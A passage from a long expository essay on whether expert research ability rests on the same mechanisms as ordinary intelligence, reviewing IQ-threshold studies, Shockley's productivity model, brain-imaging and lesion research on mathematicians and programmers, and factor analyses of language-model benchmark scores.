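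Weiss and colleagues recommend abandoning the threshold, but their data can't completely rule it out. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above the equivalent of 120. With samples this small, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.3 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Their stronger argument is that nobody has given a good reason why the relationship should change at any particular score. Wai and Brown's review reaches a similar conclusion. They found that several studies that reported a threshold were small, that the thresholds were inconsistent, and that larger studies had not found one.

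The most recent large study has far more people with high scores. In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. The students' average IQ was about 120, and they had 11.6 ideas on average. The study found no significant change in the relationship between IQ and number of ideas at an IQ of 120. The best-fitting line bent at 102. Below that, ten more IQ points went with about one extra idea, and above it with about 0.3 of an idea.

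The benefit of more intelligence is much smaller above 102, which Chiang and colleagues interpret as support for a threshold. But the usual threshold hypothesis is that the benefit disappears, and here it doesn't. The evidence for the bend is also weaker than they suggest. On a standard measure that penalises complicated models, the bent line scores only about two points better than a straight one, while they treat a difference of six to ten as strong evidence. The best place for the bend also differed by age, from 110 among children under 10 to 95 among the oldest students, which would be odd if a fixed level of intelligence were enough for creativity.

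Either result would be only indirect evidence about scientists, because listing uses for a newspaper takes minutes and Chiang and colleagues counted the ideas without judging how good they were. Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *The Road to Creative Achievement*, mention that their earlier work had found thresholds for tests of creative potential but none for real creative achievements, such as having sold one's work. The evidence from careers also suggests that there is no threshold for real achievement.

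### Necessary but not sufficient

Weiss and colleagues trace the threshold hypothesis to a misreading of the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who suggested that a high IQ was almost necessary for creativity but did not guarantee it. If he was right, a graph of creativity against intelligence would be roughly triangular, because almost nobody with low intelligence would be highly creative, while highly intelligent people would be found at every level of creativity. This pattern doesn't imply that extra intelligence stops helping above some threshold, and Guilford found no threshold when he looked for one.

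Reasonable evidence supports his weaker claim. *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010) analyzes five years of student records from the University of Oregon. Students with mathematics SAT scores below about 600 very rarely did well enough in physics or mathematics to enter graduate school. There was no such floor in history, sociology, English or biology. Wai and Brown also cite research that found people with below-average reasoning in childhood were unlikely to have high creative achievement in middle age.

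A floor of this kind need not mean that something switches on at 600. Suppose again that test scores and research ability correlate at 0.5 and both follow bell curves, and define an outstanding researcher as someone at least three standard deviations above the average in research ability, or about one person in 740. The chance that someone is outstanding then depends on their test score as follows:

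| Test score, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being outstanding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |

In the calculation, hardly anyone with an average score succeeds, and most people with exceptional scores still fail. A high score therefore looks necessary but not sufficient, even though the calculation includes no minimum score, because a high standard for success is enough to produce this pattern. The Oregon results thus fit the continuity answer without any special explanation, although they don't rule out a real minimum for learning university physics.

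### Why eminent scientists can have modest scores

In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman tested Californian schoolchildren and selected those with very high IQs for a study of genius. He turned away Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Lubinski and Benbow blame Terman's test, which relied heavily on verbal questions, and believe that a mathematics test would have identified both boys.

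They may be right, but even a good test would miss many such people. If two measures correlate at $r$ and follow bell curves, someone who is $z$ standard deviations above average on one is expected to be $rz$ above average on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, a researcher four standard deviations above the mean in research ability, or about one person in 30,000, has an expected test score of

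$$0.5\times4=2$$

standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 130. Individual scores would still vary around that average, and about 65% of these researchers would fall outside the top 1% on the test. Two missed Nobel laureates are therefore poor evidence that the test measures nothing relevant to physics.

If test scores and scientific achievement have any correlation below 1, eminent scientists will on average have less exceptional scores than achievements, so this finding is not by itself evidence of a separate mechanism. Researchers should instead check whether eminent scientists' scores are well above average, as a substantial correlation implies, or close to average, as a correlation near zero implies. University admissions complicate this comparison, because selecting students by test scores would raise scientists' average score even if the tests had nothing to do with research.

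The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Wai and Brown cite a review of many studies that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and scientific achievement, which would give the same researcher an expected IQ of only about 111. That correlation probably understates the link with research ability, because the studies relied mostly on self-reported achievements and the review excluded gifted samples. But even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variance unexplained. Knowledge, motivation, luck and measurement error could account for the rest, and so could some process that the tests don't measure.

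### Shockley's eight factors

Shockley later offered an explanation of why some researchers produce so much more than others. In 1957 he studied publication records at large American laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that a few scientists published many times as much as their colleagues. He suggested that publishing a paper depends on eight things:

1. thinking of a good problem
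2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing well enough
6. making use of criticism
7. submitting the paper to a journal
8. persisting with the changes the journal asks for.

In Shockley's model these factors multiply. A brilliant problem leads to no paper if the scientist never writes up the result, however good they are at everything else. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight will produce

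$$1.5^8\approx25.6$$

or about 26 times as many papers. Nobody in this example is 26 times better at anything. If someone is 50% better at seven of the factors but only a tenth as good at the eighth, their advantage falls from 26 times to 1.7.

The model also explains why output is so lopsided. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. When the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, output itself has a long tail, with most people near the bottom and a few far ahead. Jauk and colleagues found a similar pattern in 297 adults, whose participation in creative activities followed a bell curve while their creative achievements were lopsided. More intelligent people also achieved more with the same amount of activity, as we would expect if intelligence and activity multiply.

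Shockley's model, like the fifty-step proof, shows that large gaps in output can arise without a separate mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out. His first factor is the ability to think of a good problem, and the model doesn't explain how people do that. Large gaps could also come from funding, students and reputation, which successful scientists accumulate and use to produce more.

### Why abilities go together

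If Shockley's eight factors were independent and one researcher in six had a 50% advantage on each, only about one in 1.7 million would have that advantage on all eight. If the factors tend to go together, as mental test scores do, such people would be far more common. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this pattern in test scores, called the positive manifold, and the explanations have different implications for research.

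Spearman proposed that every test draws on one common resource, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. If research uses the same resource, people with more of it should be better at both research and everyday reasoning. His proposal best fits the simplest version of continuity, the view that ordinary thinking and expert research rest on the same mechanisms.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no common resource is needed. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 40 of them at random. Two tests will share 16 on average, because 40% of the 40 that one test uses will also be among those the other uses. If the processes matter equally, the correlation between the tests is the shared proportion:

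$$\frac{16}{40}=0.4$$

All the tests then correlate positively, although no single process is used in all of them. If research also uses 40 of the 100 processes, it will correlate with everyday tests to the same extent. Research and ordinary thinking would then share some processes but not others, so the question of whether they use the same mechanism would have no yes-or-no answer.

In the model of abilities that help one another grow, which van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006, the abilities start out unrelated. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, and what the child learns makes further reasoning easier. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own starting potential, $K$, plus a fraction $m$ of the other ability:

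$$x_1=K_1+mx_2 \qquad\qquad x_2=K_2+mx_1$$

If the potentials are unrelated and vary equally, solving these equations gives a correlation between the abilities of

$$\frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

so $m=0.2$ is enough for a correlation of about 0.38. Research ability could then grow out of everyday abilities and strengthen them in return, even if it began as something separate. A correlation in adults would reveal nothing about whether the two had a common origin.

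Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it gives a few general processes a special role. Most tests require people to keep information in mind and ignore distractions, and each also requires specific skills, such as knowing words or rotating shapes. The general processes act as a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of a question will fail it whether it concerns words or shapes, even with a large vocabulary. Most scientific work also involves keeping several things in mind at once, so the theory predicts that research ability will correlate with performance on everyday tests while also depending on specific skills.

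All of these explanations account for the positive correlations that psychologists observe, and none requires a mechanism used only for research. But only Spearman's implies that a single cause lies behind every mental ability. The success of high scorers in science is therefore much better evidence that research and ordinary thinking share some mechanisms than that they share all of them.

### Do correlations weaken at high ability?

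If a specialised mechanism became important at high levels of ability, different abilities might correlate less strongly among very able people. Kovacs and Conway report weaker correlations at higher scores, which would fit this. Weiss and colleagues cite some evidence for the effect but note that researchers have offered surprisingly little explanation for it.

Part of the weakening could be an artefact. Any group of high scorers has a narrow range of scores, which lowers correlations, as in the calculation for scientists. Ordinary tests also have few questions hard enough to distinguish between very able people, so chance has a larger effect on their scores.

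Selection can also create uneven abilities that look like specialisation. Lubinski and Benbow report that some people in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores only around the cut-off for the top 1%. Someone that rare is about 3.7 standard deviations above average in mathematics. If mathematical and verbal scores correlate at 0.5 at every level of ability, their expected verbal score is less than 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is below the top 1%.

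If the correlations between test scores really are weaker among high scorers, process overlap theory explains this without a special mechanism. High scorers rarely fail because they lose track of a problem, so their results depend more on specific skills, which vary separately. A mechanism that only some gifted people have could produce the same pattern. The tests in these studies measure abilities such as vocabulary and abstract reasoning, so they can't show whether such a mechanism is involved in research.

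The careers of the precocious children show that specific abilities matter among very able people. Researchers gave 563 of them tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how an object looks when turned. Those who had patents by age 48 had tended to be better at spatial than verbal reasoning as teenagers, while those who had published in the humanities or social sciences showed the reverse. Those with scientific publications had tended to be good at mathematics, verbal reasoning and spatial reasoning. Mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in the kind of creative work people did, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. But people also use spatial reasoning for everyday tasks, such as packing a suitcase or reading a map.

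## Brain scans and brain injury in experts and non-experts

Brain scans can test more directly than exam scores whether very able people use a mechanism that others lack. If research ability has its own mechanism, some part of the brain might be active during expert problems but not everyday ones. Neuroscientists have looked for such areas in professional mathematicians, and at first sight they seem to have found them.

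### Mathematicians in the scanner

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 equally qualified academics from the humanities and related fields, who had taken no mathematics courses since school. The study used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as brain areas become more or less active.

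Participants heard a short statement, thought about it for four seconds, then pressed a button to classify it as true, false or meaningless. There were 72 statements about advanced mathematics, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and 18 about general knowledge, including one about whether debtors in ancient Greece became slaves. A third of each kind were meaningless, and random guessing would get 33% right.

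| | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 63% | 65% |
| Other academics | 37% | 64% |

While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in the intraparietal sulci (grooves towards the top and back of the brain), in the lower part of the temporal lobes, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. It stayed high for about 15 seconds. Algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all produced nearly the same pattern. General knowledge did not activate these areas, and neither did advanced mathematics in the other academics.

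The other academics barely understood the mathematics, and the areas of their brains that responded to it overlapped with those that responded to nonsense about other subjects. So the difference between the groups, which looks like what the separate-mechanism answer predicts, may show only that people can't think about a statement they don't understand.

Easy mathematics makes for a fairer comparison. Both groups did subtractions such as 7 − 2 and looked at numerals, and these tasks activated the same parietal and temporal areas in everyone. Averaging many brains can create a false overlap, because neighbouring areas may lie in slightly different places in different people, so Amalric and Dehaene also checked each person separately. In these areas, the detailed pattern of activity during advanced mathematics was more like the pattern during subtraction than the one during ordinary sentences.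 Mathematicians seem to do advanced mathematics with areas that non-mathematicians use for simple subtraction.

Language areas were active while participants listened to the statements, but they contributed very little once the mathematicians began thinking about the mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene take this as evidence against the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that mathematical ability is an abstraction from language. They accept that language may help children learn mathematical concepts.

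Judging a statement in four seconds is a long way from research, however. Someone who spotted every meaningless statement and guessed the rest would score

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times1+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx67\%$$

which is slightly better than the mathematicians did. They did tell true statements from false ones more often than chance would predict, but not by much. Nor did they have to choose a problem, construct a proof or decide whether to abandon one. The experiment shows which areas people use to understand advanced mathematics, which is only part of expert research ability.

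### Mathematics or effort?

The areas that responded to mathematics largely overlap with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active during many kinds of difficult tasks. So the mathematicians may simply have been trying harder when they thought about mathematics.

Amalric and Dehaene tested this by asking the mathematicians after the scan to rate how difficult each statement was. Mathematical statements that a person found easy still produced more activity than general-knowledge statements the same person found hard. Hard mathematical statements produced no more activity than easy ones.

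Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, went further and gave 14 mathematicians much simpler statements. Some were identities that the participants knew by heart, such as

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2+2ab$$

The mathematicians judged these identities in 0.88 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds for facts about music, painting, literature or films. The identities still activated the mathematical areas, unlike the cultural facts.

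These results make it unlikely that the areas respond to difficulty alone. The multiple-demand network may respond to the work of keeping track of several things at once, however hard or easy people find it. Someone checking a claim about compact groups has to keep several definitions in mind and combine them, and someone listening to even a familiar formula has to keep track of its parts. A question about what happened to Greek debtors can be difficult in a different way, because someone who can't remember the answer may not get far by thinking harder.

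A better test would be to give the same mathematicians a demanding non-mathematical task, such as remembering the positions of several squares, and check whether it activated the same spots in the brain. The 2016 experiment did not include such a task.

Amalric and Dehaene accept that the areas are not specific to mathematics. They suggest that the network supports flexible, abstract reasoning about new problems and contributes little when people rely on stored knowledge. Whether the areas respond to numbers or to a certain kind of mental work has limited bearing on the dispute over research ability, because people who are not mathematicians use them too.

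### Reading computer code

Programming is even newer than writing, so nobody can have inherited a brain area for it either. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) studied adults who could already program. They first located the multiple-demand network in each participant by comparing brain activity when the person remembered the positions of eight squares and of four. They located the language areas by comparing activity for sentences and for made-up words.

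Twenty-four people then read short programs in the programming language Python, and 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. They had to predict what each program would do. In other trials, they read a similar problem in plain English. For example, someone might see code that adds the first three numbers in a list, or a sentence asking for the same sum. Since the sum is the same, the difference in brain activity should come from reading the code.

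In both programming languages, code activated the multiple-demand network more than English did, even though participants generally took longer on the English problems. The response was spread across most of the network. No part of the network specialised in code, and a whole-brain search found no area elsewhere that did. The language areas responded less to code than to English, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words.

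Learning to program therefore seems to depend heavily on brain areas that people already use for other demanding tasks. But the programs were short, and most participants had only a few years' experience. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that specialised areas might develop in people who program professionally for many years.

*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* provides some evidence against this. It describes scans of 15 programmers with 5 to 22 years' experience, and they too used frontal and parietal areas when they read code. These areas overlapped with those they used for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, for mathematics.

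The experienced programmers' scans also show that activity in the same place is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Within the shared network, the pattern of activity differed between code that repeats an instruction and code that chooses between two instructions. Each point in a scan combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, which may be doing different things in different tasks.

So the scans count against a separate area for expert thinking, but they can't distinguish the continuity answer from the added-skills answer.

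### What people lose after brain injury

A brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Injuries give better evidence of which areas are necessary, because researchers can see what people can no longer do. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain.

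They used scans of 63 healthy people to map the multiple-demand network and scans of 220 to map the language areas. The maps give the proportion of healthy people in whom each point in the brain, $v$, belongs to the network in question. If we call this proportion $p_v$, and let $L_v$ be 1 where a patient's brain is damaged and 0 elsewhere, the amount of damage to the network is

$$\sum_v L_v\,p_v$$

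multiplied by the volume of a single point. Damage to a spot that belongs to the network in nearly everyone therefore counts for more than damage near its edge.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language areas, the correlation was only 0.04. When patients had a minute to list words beginning with a particular letter, damage to the language areas predicted worse performance after allowing for general reasoning ability, but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

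This is a double dissociation, though the correlations are modest. Damage to the multiple-demand network explains only about 9% of the variation in how much reasoning ability people lost. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, so they could not see what happens when the language areas fail badly. They estimated each patient's reasoning ability before the injury partly from a reading test. If damage to the language areas lowered some patients' reading scores, it also lowered these estimates and hid part of their loss.

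Larger studies consistently show that the frontal areas matter, but their findings differ on the rest of the network. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked g in 241 patients to frontal and parietal areas and the fibres between them. But among the 227 patients in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, only those with frontal damage did worse on a difficult reasoning test, especially if the damage was on the right. The parietal areas that are so active in mathematicians may therefore matter less for general reasoning than the scans suggest.

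The back of the left parietal lobe seems to matter for calculation. According to *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, people who lose the ability to calculate usually have damage there, often including the intraparietal sulcus.

### Mathematics without language

Some people keep their mathematical abilities after losing most of their language. Amalric and Dehaene's 2019 paper cites two reports of such patients, by Varley and colleagues (2005) and Klessinger and colleagues (2007). The second describes a man with severe aphasia who could still do algebra. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen reported the opposite pattern in 1997, in patients who lost mathematical skills but kept their language. Like the scans, these cases suggest that mathematics and language depend on at least partly different brain areas in adults.

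Brain damage can impair some arithmetical abilities and spare others. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with aphasia who was very bad at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at deriving them from others. Someone like this might forget that 6 × 7 is 42 but work it out by starting from 6 × 6 = 36 and adding 6. Another patient, who had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, had lost many arithmetical facts but still understood quantities and was outstanding at number Sudoku.

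Such cases can mislead, because doctors are more likely to write up a surprising patient than a typical one. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* includes a study of seven people with semantic dementia whose calculation was markedly impaired.

There is also evidence that some kinds of language loss do harm reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports a card-sorting test in which patients had to work out the rule from feedback. About 70% of the patients found at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. An injury that destroys comprehension may also damage nearby areas that people need for reasoning, so this doesn't prove that reasoning depends on understanding words. But the difference between the groups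 does make the grammar cases a poor guide to how losing language as a whole affects reasoning.

If people can still do mathematics with little language, then general cognition involves more than one mechanism, and a person can lose one while keeping another. This finding would fit Thomson's model of many small processes better than Spearman's model of a single resource. Advanced mathematics may use some parts of ordinary thinking heavily and others hardly at all.

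### Differences between mathematicians' brains and other people's

Amalric and Dehaene did find some differences between mathematicians and other academics. Written formulas activated more of the lower temporal cortex in mathematicians, most plausibly because they see so many formulas. Mathematicians also had a weaker response to faces in a nearby area on the right.

Amalric and Dehaene warn that they don't know whether training caused this difference or whether it affects behaviour, so it doesn't establish that mathematics had taken over space the brain normally uses for faces. In *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise* (2019), Popescu, Sader and colleagues gave a face recognition test to 19 mathematicians and 19 humanities academics at Oxford. The mathematicians averaged 47.9 out of 54 and the others 48.5, which is no meaningful difference.

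The mathematicians were also no better at judging quantities by eye. This counts against the idea that an unusually good sense of number makes someone a mathematician, although advanced mathematics could still use the same brain areas as that sense. The mathematicians did better at imagining rotated objects and at several tests of logic and memory.

Popescu and colleagues mainly looked for structural differences in the mathematicians' brains. When they searched the whole brain, they found no difference in grey matter density that survived correction for the number of places checked. In areas chosen beforehand, mathematicians had denser grey matter in one part of the right parietal lobe but less dense grey matter in the right intraparietal sulcus and a left frontal area. An earlier study had found denser grey matter in mathematicians in that left frontal area. Some studies have found lower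 density in the right intraparietal sulcus in people with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with arithmetic.

With 19 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in a single area. It will often miss smaller differences, especially when it corrects for searching the whole brain. The mathematicians also scored about 11 points higher on the non-verbal part of an IQ test. When Popescu and colleagues took this into account, the left frontal difference was no longer significant.

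Scans of people at rest have produced more striking claims on weaker evidence. Shim, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise*, scanned 21 mathematicians and 23 other people while they lay still and looked at a fixed point. They divided the brain into 112 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. Forty-six pairs differed between the groups at the 1% level of significance. But 112 regions make

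$$\frac{112\times111}{2}=6{,}216$$

pairs, so even if mathematicians' brains were no different, we would expect about 62 pairs to differ by chance.

Shim and colleagues then trained a program to tell mathematicians from the others using these connections, and it classified about 91% of them correctly. They tested the program on each person after training it on everyone else, which is normally sound. However, they had already used all 44 people to choose 46 connections that separated the two groups, so the program might do much worse with new people.

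The location of the mathematical areas seems more consistent than these differences in brain structure and resting activity. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) reports scans of three blind mathematicians, one blind from birth. All three used a network similar to that of sighted mathematicians, so people can develop it without seeing numerals or diagrams. This fits Dehaene's theory that new skills take over brain areas with suitable older functions, but three people are too few to show how much blind mathematicians vary.

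The blind mathematicians also used parts of the brain that normally process vision. Amalric and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians may have been forming mental images, or that these areas had acquired a new function. If the second explanation is right, the same part of the brain can have very different functions in different people.

### Does training cause the differences?

Mathematicians' brains may differ from other people's because of years of practice, or people whose brains already differ may be more likely to become mathematicians. Scanning both groups once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

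Daniel Ansari, a cognitive neuroscientist who reviewed the 2016 paper before publication, proposed teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, he said that nearly everyone uses these areas for arithmetic, but few people go on to learn advanced mathematics. It was unclear whether expertise changes how people do arithmetic or whether learning arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced mathematics. Research on children suggests influence in both directions. Their early sense of number predicts their later mathematics scores, and mathematical education makes that sense more precise.

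In the most useful version of Ansari's study, researchers would scan volunteers, teach group theory to a randomly chosen half, and scan everyone again months later. If only the students developed a stronger response to formulas, training would be the cause. If some students learned much faster than others, the first scans might show whether their brains differed before the training.

An older experiment on arithmetic shows that training can change which brain areas people use. Delazer and colleagues (2005), as described in Amalric and Dehaene's 2019 paper, taught people a complicated new operation. Learning a strategy for calculating the answer led to more activity in the intraparietal sulci, while drilling the answers led to more activity in the nearby angular gyri. Two adults' brain activity may therefore differ because of how they learned something, even if they began with very similar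 brains.

Ansari's study would still show more about how people understand mathematics than about how they discover it. Studying group theory for a few months might let someone judge the statement about compact groups, but it would not make them a research mathematician.

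## Whether AI abilities rise together and whether training one lifts the others

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. AI researchers can copy a model, give one copy further training only in mathematics, and compare the two, which is impossible with people. They can also give hundreds of models the same tests and check whether the models that do well on one do well on the rest. Training experiments are the stronger evidence about mechanisms, because test scores can rise together for many reasons.

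### A general factor in AI scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

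Krakauer then looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, as psychologists often do to calculate g. This method, principal component analysis, first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5 for five benchmarks. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The best weighted sum is called the first component, and its variance, the first eigenvalue, was 4.50. A single number therefore captures

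$$\frac{4.50}{5}=90\%$$

of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% for g in people. The next-best number captures only 7%. All five weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's score on this general factor is practically its average mark.

Larger studies also found one dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones and analysed the remaining 591. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and statistical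 methods. An earlier study of only 29 models found three factors, though its statistical model fitted the data poorly.

AI models that score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others (a "positive manifold"), and this pattern seems at least as strong as it is in humans. Psychologists have explained the human pattern without assuming a single underlying ability, and some explanations for the AI pattern are even simpler.

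### Newer and larger models

One explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose four models from 2020 each score 20 or 30 on two benchmarks, with one model for each possible combination, and four models from 2024 do the same with scores of 70 or 80. Within either year, a model's score on one benchmark doesn't predict its score on the other, so the correlation is zero. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because every 2024 model beats every 2020 model on both tests. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

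Krakauer tested this explanation by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and checking whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date. Release dates explained 47% to 72% of the variance in the scores. After Krakauer removed this trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the general factor still accounted for 77% of the variance. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor but probably not most of it.

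Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, meaning the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns argues in a master's thesis that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, answering questions about a table of penguins and keeping track of objects as people swap them. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. This factor was moderately related to size, which accounted for 47% of the differences in models' scores on it.

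Kearns's alternative analysis corrects for model size and for the curve that scores follow as size increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The dominant general factor then splits into two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) and a smaller third (14%). Another version corrects only for the curve, without using model size, and gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The correction for the curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, and correcting for size seems to have made little difference.

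The tasks also remained correlated when Kearns removed the effect of size directly. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance across the 19 tasks. The lower percentage is still in the usual range for people. Kearns is right that size matters, but something besides size also makes these abilities correlate.

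The three factors in Kearns's alternative analysis become important at different model sizes. Counting and looking things up improve first, in smaller models, then logical deduction and sarcasm in somewhat larger ones, and following a long series of changes mostly in the largest. Abilities can therefore depend on the same cause and still appear at different times. Ordinary adults can do all of these things, so the sequence doesn't show how far research ability would lag behind these abilities.

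Even if size or release date explained the whole general factor, that would not show whether the abilities share a mechanism. A larger model trained on more text may learn physics and small talk by different processes.

Controlling for date and size also does not remove the effects of shared training text or of tuning for well-known benchmarks. Some of the text contains benchmark questions, and a model trained on one test's questions may well have been trained on another's.

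### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. This is how much of the variance the first component captured on four of the benchmarks (all except the graduate science questions) in each period:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
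| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, appeared in the last period. They work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. If they had become much better at mathematics without improving at much else, the general factor should indeed have weakened.

But the 64% figure comes from only four models. To see what chance alone would produce, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. It would do so more often with four models, because chance correlations are larger in small samples. Krakauer accepts that the test can't be applied to the last period. We therefore can't conclude from the 64% figure that the general factor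 had weakened, or even that these four models had one.

The earlier part of the decline has better support. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Reasoning models can't have caused this drop, because they arrived later. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation, including training aimed at programming. Another possible cause is that the best models were nearing full marks on the easier benchmarks. As with scientists' test scores, a narrower range weakens correlations even if nothing else has changed.

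Krakauer also concludes that models trade one skill off against another. After removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But this is what the calculation would produce without any trade-off. The general factor is nearly the average of the five scores, so removing it leaves how far each score is above or below the model's own average. These differences must add up to zero, which means that a model above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With $k$ tests that vary equally around the average, the mean correlation has to be

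$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

or −0.25 for five tests.

The pairs of benchmarks that stay positively correlated are more informative. School arithmetic stayed correlated with short programs, and competition mathematics with graduate science. Krakauer interprets the first pair as carrying out procedures and the second as reasoning. They could equally be an easier pair and a harder pair, since models approach full marks on easy tests earlier. If ordinary and expert abilities were unrelated in AI, we would expect little correlation between school arithmetic and graduate science. Yet when Krakauer removed only the time trend, their correlation was 0.47, the lowest of any pair but clearly positive.

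### Basic tests of thinking

A general factor only summarises the tests that go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore also gave ten models written and picture versions of three tests that psychologists use to measure basic abilities in people. In the first, the model has to find the missing pattern in a grid. In the second, it has to find all the tokens hidden in a set of boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the third, it has to sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

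When the tests were given as text, the best models matched or beat the human volunteers on all three. GPT-5 got a perfect score on the harder version of the box test, while people averaged 0.84 out of 1. The models did much worse with pictures. On the harder box test, people scored 0.89, GPT-5 scored 0.63, and six of the ten models scored below 0.05. When Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose to 0.99, although the description contained no new information about the boxes. On the picture version of the pattern puzzles, people get about 81% right, while the best model, Qwen3-VL, got 49% and GPT-5 got 28%.

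Only 11 people took the box and card tests, and only nine took the written puzzles. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures much better. Still, the results show that a model can score highly on a general factor and fail at something most people find easy, because most of the usual benchmarks are in writing. The average score on the three basic tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on the standard benchmarks, while scores on the picture puzzles alone correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, that second figure has a margin of error of about 0.6 in either direction, so it is weak evidence that the picture puzzles and the standard benchmarks are unrelated.

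People and models also failed for different reasons. In the box test, the models always had a record of their earlier moves, while people normally had to remember theirs. When Haznitrama and colleagues provided the record to them too, people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so their main difficulty was memory. The weaker models chose impossible boxes even with the record. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did. The other eight models showed no such agreement or tended to do better where people did worse. Similar scores can therefore come from different processes, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from a general factor.

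### Whether any of the benchmarks involve research

None of Krakauer's five benchmarks involves research. Graduate science questions require expert knowledge, but someone else has chosen each question and knows the answer, so answering them is more like taking a doctoral exam than doing research.

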